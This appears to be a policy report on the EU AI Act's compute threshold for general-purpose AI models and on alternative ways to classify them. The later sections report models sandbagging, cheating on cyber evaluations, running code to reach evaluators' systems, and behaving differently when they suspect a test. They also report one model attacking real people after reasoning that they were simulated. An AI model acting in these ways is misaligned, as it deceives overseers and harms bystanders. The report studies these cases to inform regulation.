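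Leaving inference out of the total makes practical sense because a developer cannot know in advance how many attempts a customer will make. Adding up all the inference would mostly measure popularity, since a chatbot that answers billions of simple questions uses a lot of compute without becoming more dangerous. The use that worries regulators may take very little compute. If an attacker made a thousand attempts at one problem with the 37-billion-parameter model above, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model of that size.

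The argument is weaker for reasoning models. Their developers train them to reason at length, set limits on how long they reason, and usually run them on servers the developers own or rent. A company that sells fast and slow settings of the same model has decided how much inference its customers can buy, and it can test the model at the slow setting before release.

Ansari argues that the law should therefore also reach the stage at which people use a model. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rest on features that major providers already sell or use. For monitoring, providers can already record:

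- the number of tokens in each request and answer;
- the tokens spent on hidden reasoning, separately from the visible answer;
- the region that handled the request, though not the exact chips;
- the account that sent it, with logs that investigators could follow up.

A regulator could convert the token counts into FLOP by multiplying them by twice the number of active parameters, but many companies keep that number secret. Generating 20,000 tokens takes 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP with an 8-billion-parameter model and 50 times as much, 1.6 × 10^16, with a 400-billion-parameter one. Ansari considers measuring the energy used by each request speculative because no provider in the study offers it. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer still needs research because generating such proofs for large models takes far too much computation.

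The 15 existing features are not necessarily reliable evidence. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of the 20 agreed exactly on five. In the study, 13 of the 20 methods are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model on its own servers, because nearly all of them rely on the operator to report honestly. People who download an open model and run it at home leave no shared record.

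Ansari also acknowledges that heavy inference will become harder to recognise by its compute as models become more efficient. Privacy is a further obstacle, because a log of individual requests can reveal what a person asked about an illness or a legal problem, whereas a training run reveals a company's plans. Ansari compares such monitoring to the surveillance of communications and says it is unsettled whether existing privacy law would allow it in enough detail. A government would therefore need a stronger justification to obtain these logs than to obtain a company's training figures.

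### Do strong results still need a large base model?

A common reply is that training compute remains a useful guide because these techniques don't work without a good base model. Erben, Negele and colleagues describe pre-training as a necessary foundation for later techniques. They cite research suggesting that reasoning improves markedly across many tests at around 1.6 billion parameters. The measurements above support the view that some foundation is necessary, since repeated attempts do not help a model that never succeeds.

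Larger base models still do better, other things being equal. In a newsletter, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. Its weak commercial reception came from the success of cheaper techniques elsewhere and does not show that pre-training had stopped working.

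But the necessary base model can be pre-trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for both DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, 100 to 200 times less than for GPT-4.5. More recently, DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash with compute equal to a quarter of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reports that the model's remaining weaknesses were factual knowledge and complex tasks that require it to act on its own. A large base model therefore seems to matter most for these, and much less for problems that a model can reason through step by step.

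Distillation complicates the measure because a small student model may depend on a large model that someone else trained. If the American accusations are right, several Chinese models were built partly on Claude and GPT. In that case, strong results do require a large base model, but not necessarily one trained by the developer who achieves them. A threshold can still apply to the company that trains the teacher, but it does not extend to a small student that learns the teacher's abilities, and those abilities can spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

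## Where should the threshold be set, and how should it change?

The right compute threshold depends on which models legislators want to cover. They would have to lower it over time to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If they want to cover only the leading models, they would have to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing. The EU's threshold has been 10^25 FLOP since December 2023 and no longer suits either aim very well.

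### Two aims, two numbers

Epoch AI estimates that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a fifth of that when negotiators agreed on it. If David Sacks's rough figure of 10^27 FLOP for today's leading models is right, a threshold set at a fifth of the largest run would now be 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But a threshold meant to catch any model that matches a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023 would have to fall to between 4.4 × 10^23 and 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the compute needed halves every 8 to 16 months. The first threshold is roughly 100 to 450 times the second.

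Heim and Koessler give several other reasons to raise a threshold. Officials may learn that the models just above it pose little risk. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies may also exceed it, which would make the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive.

Society may also adapt, which would support a higher threshold. A model that can find flaws in software is most dangerous when it is new, and less so once defenders have used similar models to repair the flaws. But social changes can also support a lower threshold. Heim and Koessler include the number and skill of malicious actors among the things that change, and if more people learn to misuse a model, it becomes more dangerous without further training.

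A practical drawback of lowering the threshold is that it would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that, at the end of 2023, Epoch AI's data included 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. The counts at the two lower levels are probably too low, because the data cover only notable models. Erben, Negele and colleagues add that a lower threshold would also cover old models unless the law exempted those developed before a set date. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and would use other rules to deal with abilities that spread to models trained with less compute.

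### How many models have passed it?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Only two have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, so a few of them may also have passed 10^26. The 33 models come from a dozen developers, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

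Kumar and Manning forecast how these numbers will grow by 2028. They assumed total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40 percent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table shows their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. The counts are cumulative, so they include models that companies later withdraw.

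| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| **2026** | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| **2027** | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| **2028** | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

These figures are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover, because some of the models will never reach the EU market and companies that modify other developers' models may add to the total. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their ranges. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years.

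Early counts of models above 10^25 FLOP were close to the forecast. Epoch AI counted 24 at the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025. The same pace would have given about 42 by the end of the year, against a median forecast of 45. Models above 10^26 FLOP were appearing more slowly, with two by mid-2025 against a forecast of seven by December, perhaps because developers had become less eager to scale up pre-training. Transformer reports that many people saw GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a disappointment and took it as evidence against larger runs.

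No later public count seems to exist, but there is evidence about the supply of computation. Kumar and Manning relied mainly on a projection in which the world's stock of AI computation grows 2.25-fold a year and the share of it in use grows 1.5-fold, for combined growth of about 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. With the same growth in use, the combined figure would be 3.9, close to the 4.1 in the forecast. The supply therefore looks sufficient for the forecast to come true. It is much less clear how much of that supply developers have put into large training runs rather than experiments and inference.

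### Should the EU move to 10^26?

Erben, Negele and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought 10^25 would catch too many models, including ones from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, but wrote that it might be reasonable if the EU meant to cover a broader range.

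The advice did not fit that aim very well in mid-2025. A threshold of 10^26 would then have covered Grok-3, possibly Claude Opus 4, and perhaps a few of the eight models on Epoch AI's list that had no compute figure. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered 12 models on the list, or up to 20 if all eight were above it, which is almost exactly the study's target. Thresholds do not have to be powers of ten, though legislators seem to prefer them.

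A threshold of 10^26 probably fits better now. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 17 new models above it in 2026, but about 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, so the EU would soon have to raise the threshold again to stay within the target.

The study's main practical argument is that officials cannot assess a large number of models, which is a fair concern given the 36-person team that Stan described. But the study's projections of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 count was close to the bottom of that range. Companies have to test their own models, so a longer list gives officials more models to choose from without obliging them to test each one. Officials can also review one company's safety procedures for several models at once.

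Raising the threshold would also exclude some leading models, possibly including GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the estimate based on GPT-4's compute.

Erben, Negele and colleagues had warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time. OpenAI then moved somewhat in that direction with GPT-5, although the leading training runs appear to have grown again since.

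Some of the pressure for a higher threshold comes from industrial policy. France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France's Mistral is the only European developer on Epoch AI's list, and its two models there, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would both fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

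The main argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that false positives are easier to correct than false negatives. But that is true only if companies can contest the presumption quickly and cheaply, and the Commission has no deadline for answering them. Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. A faster procedure would remove much of the burden of a low threshold without exempting any model that matches the most capable ones.

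### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Legislators could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, instead of choosing a new number every few years. In a version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months, and the rules then apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

The median forecast is that such a threshold would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent ranges from 6 to 35. Setting the threshold at about a third of the largest run's compute would lower the median to 6 to 8, and setting it at about a thirtieth would raise it to 20 to 24. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily around these numbers than around a count that keeps rising.

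However, the stability comes largely from the assumptions. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much compute in total. Since each model was also about ten times as large, every step contained about the same number of models. If s is the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run, the number of models within a factor of ten of it is roughly

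ln(10) / s ≈ 2.3 / s.

Kumar and Manning assumed a range for s, the largest run's share of total compute, centred on about 16 percent, which gives a forecast of 14 or 15 models. They used the same range every year, so the forecast hardly changes. If competition increased and the largest run's share fell to 5 percent, the forecast would rise to about 46. The actual number of models varied between 7 and 19 from 2020 to 2023.

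A relative threshold can also move suddenly. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra's, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released later that month, took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is well above the old threshold but below the new one, so whether the model exceeded the threshold would have depended on when the regulator made the change. A company planning a run months ahead cannot know what its competitors will release in the meantime.

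Another weakness of a relative threshold is that an inefficient training run raises it as much as an efficient one, so the threshold can exempt competitors whose models are equally capable. Grok-3 illustrates this if its training was as inefficient as many people think.

Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run, which is harder than checking whether one model exceeds a fixed threshold. The largest run might belong to a company that does not sell in the EU or has not released the model. If the Commission used a provider's confidential figure, anyone could calculate that figure by multiplying the published threshold by ten.

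The leading developer could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. It could disclose a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP to raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and exempt its own smaller models from the rules, or keep the run secret so that its competitors remain subject to a lower threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in training compute instead of a single run, which would make this manipulation harder.

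### Scheduled reviews and expert assessment

Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. At each review, officials would consider how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. If the largest training runs grow four- to five-fold a year, they roughly double in six months, so each new threshold should allow for that growth.

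Companies would know when the threshold might change, but not always what the new threshold would be. Training usually takes two to six months, so a run could begin under one threshold and end under another. The study therefore suggests publishing non-binding projections of future thresholds. The regulator should also say in advance which threshold applies to a run that spans a change. Companies might still time their runs or disclosures around the reviews, although this would be easier to spot than a secret training run.

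Changing the threshold twice a year would be difficult under EU procedure. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that to six. A new threshold could therefore take effect just as the next review began. An annual review would be more realistic, and officials could still examine the evidence more often.

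In their chapter on updating the threshold, Erben, Negele and colleagues tentatively favour having a permanent expert body assess it continually. Its staff would follow new training methods and build knowledge that an occasional committee would lack. However, a company might face new duties at short notice. To limit this, the regulator could set a minimum time between changes, with an exception for sudden breakthroughs.

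The EU already has part of such a body in its scientific panel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel gives advice, issues alerts and helps develop tools, and its members may carry out model evaluations. But only the Commission can change the threshold.

| Method | Legal certainty | Opportunities for gaming | What outsiders must check |
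|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed number** | High | Developers can plan runs just below it | The model's training compute |
| **Relative threshold** | Low, unless the regulator sets it for fixed periods | The leading developer can disclose or hide a large run | The model's training compute and the largest run |
| **Scheduled review** | Fairly high between reviews | Developers can time runs and disclosures | The model's training compute and the threshold in force |
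| **Continuing assessment** | Lower, because changes can come at any time | Developers can choose what to tell the experts | The model's training compute and the threshold in force |

The best of these options for the EU is probably a yearly review that draws on the panel's continuing work. The review should consider the size of the largest training runs, but no formula based on that size should set the threshold automatically. This would keep a single published number in force at any time, which is the main reason a compute threshold is easy to check.

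### What the Commission has done with its power

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". That wording fits a threshold meant to follow the leading models better than one meant to catch a fixed capability. But the article also mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which can be reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, and it leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary.

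In the summer of 2025, the threshold seemed likely to change. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states at a meeting on 18 September on its plans to update it. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26. The paper called the existing threshold too blunt and said it risked covering less capable models than the legislators had intended.

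In an internal note from February, the Commission still listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, it had not committed to a change, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. As of early December, there is no public sign of a delegated act to change the threshold.

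The February note also listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority, though it was unclear whether that ruled out action this year. This could become a problem if the Commission raises the threshold before revising the criteria. More models would then fall outside the presumption, and officials would have to use the existing criteria to decide whether to designate them.

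## Would another basis for classification work better?

No other single measure clearly beats training compute. Measures can be compared by whether a regulator can know the result before release, whether an outsider can check it, how hard it is to game, and how closely it tracks capability. Capability tests track danger more closely than compute does, but officials cannot run them until the model exists, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to test the model. Training cost and company revenue are easier to establish but provide less information about the model.

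### Benchmarks, singly and in baskets

The AI Act already lets officials judge a model by benchmarks, and a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre on identifying high-impact capabilities considers using a basket of them. A basket can stay useful longer than any single test because officials can replace an outdated test and use the remaining ones to link old scores with new. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their results. If a law had named MMLU as its test in 2023, officials could no longer use it to distinguish the leading models from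 each other.

A company that wants a low score on a basket of tests also has to hold its model back on many of them at once. But an average can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose one model scores 40 percent on four general tests and 95 percent on virology, for an average of 51, while another scores 60 percent on all five. A rule covering models that average at least 55 would include the second model and miss the virology specialist. Legislators could add a separate limit for each dangerous subject, but they would have little evidence for choosing those limits. Scores can rank models, but nobody can tell from a ten-point rise how much more harm a model could do.

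OpenAI classifies its own models by capability, which is closer to what legislators care about than training compute. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. While its Astra model was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. A company can therefore apply a capability-based class before release, although OpenAI was judging its own model by its own definition.

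### A simulated network that one model always broke into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built an independent test of similar skills called Zero Energy. It is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to take over. It has stronger security than an earlier AISI range called The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute.

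The model took over the network in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it has this ability under the test conditions. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 only about 5 percent of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. Officials could not have learned from a count of training operations that one OpenAI model can take over this network and another apparently cannot.

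AISI's test is weaker evidence about real attacks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and those safeguards might have stopped a customer who tried the same thing. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A company that was monitoring its network might have caught the intrusion in the first hour.

The gap between the models may also be smaller than "always" and "never" suggest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on another set of hacking challenges, which use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 15 percent with Sol to 30 percent with Astra on Medium challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on Hard ones. Neither model solved any Elite challenges.

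A long attack can turn a moderate improvement into a switch from failure to success. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model had to complete each in turn and got only one try, its chance of finishing would be

q^32,

where q is its success rate per step. At 90 percent per step, it would finish about 3 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 72 percent. Real models can recover from mistakes, so this exaggerates the effect, but a law that looked only at completed attacks would give officials little warning. Partial progress is more informative. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI also reported that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

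In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy challenges and 17 percent of the Hard ones, so the labels did not match how difficult the challenges were for the model. A legal limit set at "Hard" tasks would have depended on the test designers' intuition about difficulty.

Hard tests also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Less than eight months after a model was reported to have completed The Last Ones, two were reported to have solved its much harder successor. A regulator that classified models this way would need staff who could keep building new ranges, which AISI does in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

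### Why a low score is weaker evidence

A model that fails a test may lack the ability or may have failed by chance. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts will fail all ten attempts in a test about 6 percent of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. Small samples also make versions hard to compare. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. But if two versions each had a 45 percent chance of success on each attempt, their results over ten attempts would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

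The testers' methods can matter even more than luck. Testers often fall short at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported that a cheap harness, or agent scaffold, then closed the gap. A regulator relying on the original ranking would have put one model in the strictest class and left out others that needed only better software.

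AISI found that raising the limit on how much compute a model may use in a test also changed its measured capability, and even how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A legal test would therefore have to specify the software and the compute budget, and be generous with both. Even then, a more inventive user might get better results from the model than the testers did.

A developer that wants to avoid extra duties could also have its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, says some models could sandbag when prompted, but there was no evidence yet of models attempting it spontaneously.

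It is difficult to detect when a model is hiding its abilities. That same month, AISI published an exercise that tested ten detection methods. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell them from genuinely weak models. Further training on a single correct example did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the genuinely weak models too.

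Other errors make scores too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the monitor it used may have missed some cases. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A model that steals an answer scores higher than it should, although the theft may show some hacking skill. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did as well as its score.

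### Models that suspect a test

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of cases in an alignment test. Alignment tests examine how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to misbehave, whereas capability tests measure how well it can do a task. Testers can therefore hardly ever assume that this model takes their scenario for real use. The result does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior, or that it would lower the model's score on a capability test. Suspicion could instead make the model try harder, as students usually do when they know they are sitting an exam.

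In Anthropic's own audit, a judge model scored whether readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. There was good evidence of this in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect is, or even whether it makes the model behave better or worse. This is a serious problem for classifying models by tests, because officials can't correct a score for a bias without knowing its size and direction.

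A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises testers to treat such conduct as important evidence of a problem even when the model believes nothing is real. The incident also shows that testing for dangerous abilities can put outsiders at risk, which counting training operations does not.

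### Training cost, users and company size

Training cost is training compute multiplied by the price per operation. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run implies that $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price of computing halved, the same money would buy 2.9 × 10^26. A fixed cost threshold therefore rises in FLOP terms as chips get cheaper, which keeps small companies from gradually coming under the rules. But when better methods make dangerous models cheaper to train, the threshold needs to fall. DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model's final training run at about $5.6 million, far below SB 1047's $100 million threshold for newly trained models.

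A developer knows roughly what a training run will cost before it starts, but outsiders would find the cost harder to check than the compute. A company that owns its chips pays no rent for them, and one with a close cloud partner may get a discount. SB 1047 used market prices to avoid this problem, but someone would have had to determine those prices for every type of chip.

The number of users measures how many people a model could affect. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union can use it. Officials can check this number against a provider's customer records, but only after release, and nobody has a complete count of the people who run a downloaded open model. The number of users is useful for judging risks that grow with an audience, such as manipulation by a popular chatbot, but it is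 a poor guide to whether one user could do great harm. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so it did not depend on the number of customers.

Other proposals would regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They said the risks come from everything a leading developer does, including its research, its security and its internal use of unreleased models. A rule based on a company's spending on AI research would cover all of these activities. It would also still work if developers changed how they build models. For instance, OpenAI would have remained under such a rule because of its research budget, even when it cut training compute for GPT-5.

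Spending and revenue are also among the easiest figures to check, at least where a company publishes audited accounts. A developer could try to divide itself into several smaller companies, which is why California adds up the revenue of affiliates. The main weakness is that a small firm could match the leaders cheaply, for example by distilling a strong model from a competitor's outputs, and its accounts would look like any other startup's. Company size also doesn't distinguish among a large developer's dozens of models, so officials would need another measure to decide which ones deserve attention.

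### Distance from the best models

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and legislators could make that comparison the working test. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits of leading developers, likewise defines the frontier relative to the best models. Epoch AI finds that frontier models gain about 0.6 units a year on the capability scale where GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. With GPT-5 in the lead, a rule covering every model within a year's progress of the leader would have had a cutoff of about 2.05. It would have just covered GPT-4.5 and excluded the original GPT-4, which is still above the EU's compute threshold.

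A rule covering models within a set number of months of the leading ones would keep up with progress without anyone having to choose a new number, and it would automatically cover a model that caught up through better methods. But the result depends on who measures the lag. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek estimated three to six months and CAISI about eight, while AISI found that the model's hacking skills matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A six-month window would include V4-Pro under DeepSeek's estimate and exclude it under CAISI's. Under AISI's, the model could fall on either side.

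Companies could also escape such a rule by waiting. The developer of a model five months behind the leader could delay its release by two months, which would put it just outside the window if the leaders kept improving. The delay would give defenders some time to prepare, but it wouldn't change the model's abilities.

### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen. For n tokens, the measure is

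log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token),

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the loss from the scaling laws, and lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's value as about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that means the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time.

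Pachocki wants to use pre-training loss to set the pace of AI development, not to sort models for a law. Developers would agree on common limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But loss would also have an advantage over training compute as a basis for classification. If better data or a better design lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the loss still reflects what pre-training achieved. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins and forecast it from smaller runs.

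Pre-training loss doesn't capture gains from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. A limit on loss would therefore have missed most of the progress of the early reasoning models and caught much more of the recent progress.

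Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own.

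Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much models could still improve under a limit. It compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to closed models. If developers could improve models only through post-training, they would put more effort into it, and that fraction might be higher.

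Outsiders would also struggle to check the number. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, which no competitor or regulator can use. Models divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Suppose one model splits a document into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 with an average of 1.2. The first model's total loss is 250 and the second's is 240, so the model with the worse average predicted the document better. Dividing each total by the number of characters would solve this, but a regulator would still need a secret text and access to each base model. A developer that wanted its model to look weaker could leave material resembling the test text out of pre-training and teach it to the model afterwards.

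The table sets the alternatives beside training compute.

| Measure | Known before release? | Can an outsider check it? | Hard to game? | Follows capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Yes, before training | Partly, from the developer's records | Fairly hard without better methods | Roughly, but less as methods improve |
| **Capability tests** | Yes, after training | Yes, with access to the model | No, if a low score helps the company | Closely, if elicitation is good |
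| **Training cost** | Yes, before training | Partly, because prices vary | Moderately hard | Less closely than compute |
| **Number of users** | No | Yes, except for open models | Moderately hard | No, it measures exposure |
| **Company spending** | Yes | Yes, with audited accounts | Fairly hard | Only at the level of companies |
| **Distance from the best** | Yes, after training | Only by testing the leaders too | No, a company can wait | Closely for general ability |
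| **Text prediction** | Yes, after pre-training | Only with the base model and a shared text | No | Closely for pre-training only |

### Compute first, tests second

Officials who oversee research on dangerous pathogens face a similar choice. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories must register before they handle any of several dozen listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. An inspector can compare the list with the contents of a freezer. But in 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA. Horsepox was not on the list, although the same technique might help someone make smallpox. A rule about what an experiment could produce addresses that danger more directly, but experts must predict the result. A US policy published in 2024 combined the two approaches in one category, which covered work that involved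 a listed agent and could reasonably be expected to have certain dangerous results. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. His order also defined dangerous research by its possible results, such as making an agent spread more easily.

A law on AI could use compute to decide which models officials test, and use the test results to decide which models get the strictest duties. This extends the idea of compute as a first filter, because exceeding the threshold would bring only temporary duties. For example, if the law required testing above 10^25 FLOP, officials would test a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

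1. In January, the company notifies the regulator and begins to protect the model's weights.
2. Training ends in June. For six weeks, government testers use a version without safeguards, with good software and a large budget for each attempt.
3. The model's average on a basket of benchmarks is well behind the leaders, and it does poorly on the biology tests. But it completes a demanding cyber range in 2 of 10 attempts.
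4. The regulator drops the temporary duties on biological risks and keeps those on hacking. It tests again if the company retrains the model substantially or if someone finds a much better way to use it.

A compute threshold alone would have treated this model like any other above 10^25 FLOP, while a basket average alone would have cleared it.

A hypothetical set of 200 new models, 20 of them dangerous, shows which errors remain. Of the 55 models above the compute threshold, 15 are dangerous and 40 are harmless. Tests correctly flag four in five dangerous models and wrongly flag one in ten harmless ones.

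| Design | Models tested before classification | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models under full duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute alone** | 0 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| **Tests alone** | 200 | 16 | 4 | 18 |
| **Compute, then tests** | 55 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

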